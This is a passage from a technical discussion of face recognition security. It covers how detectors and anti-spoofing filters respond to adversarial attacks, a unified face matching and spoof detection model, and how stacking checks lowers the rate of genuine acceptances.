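Singh and colleagues suggest training both the detector and the embedding model on the pictures from their joint attacks, but they did not test this. They propose teaching the detector to discard faces with the large adversarial frames and to find faces with the thin ones, though the right training goal for the detector is not obvious. At a gate with an alarm, discarding a face would stop an impersonator and alert the staff. On a street camera, it would help anyone who wanted to avoid recognition, because the detector would ignore a real face.

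The same problem affects anti-spoofing models and other filters. If the system silently drops every face that a filter flags as suspicious, an attacker who wants to dodge recognition only has to trigger the filter. Operators of surveillance systems could instead record these faces for a person to review, though this would take more staff time.

*Unified Face Matching and Physical-Digital Spoofing Attack Detection* (2025) proposes one model that both recognises faces and detects attacks, whether they use a physical spoof or a digitally altered image. The model is based on the Swin Transformer, an image network, with an attack-detection module attached to its intermediate layers. The module uses both fine textures, where small traces of an attack may appear, and the broad structure of the face. The training data also includes simulated signs of physical and digital attacks.

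This covers more kinds of attack than a filter trained only on prints and screens. But sharing a network may help an attacker who has its weights, because a change to the early layers can affect both the identity vector and the attack score. A convincing test would use an attacker who targets both outputs, as Zhou's group did with separate models.

Every additional check also rejects some honest users. In an invented system, the detector finds 99% of genuine faces, the anti-spoofing model accepts 97% of those, and the matcher recognises 95% of the rest. The system as a whole then accepts

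$$0.99\times0.97\times0.95\approx 0.91$$

or about 91% of genuine attempts. Adding another filter that passes 97% of the remaining users would reduce this to about 88%. An operator who compensates by loosening the match threshold would make impersonation easier again, so the combined system needs new measurements of both genuine acceptances and successful attacks after each change.
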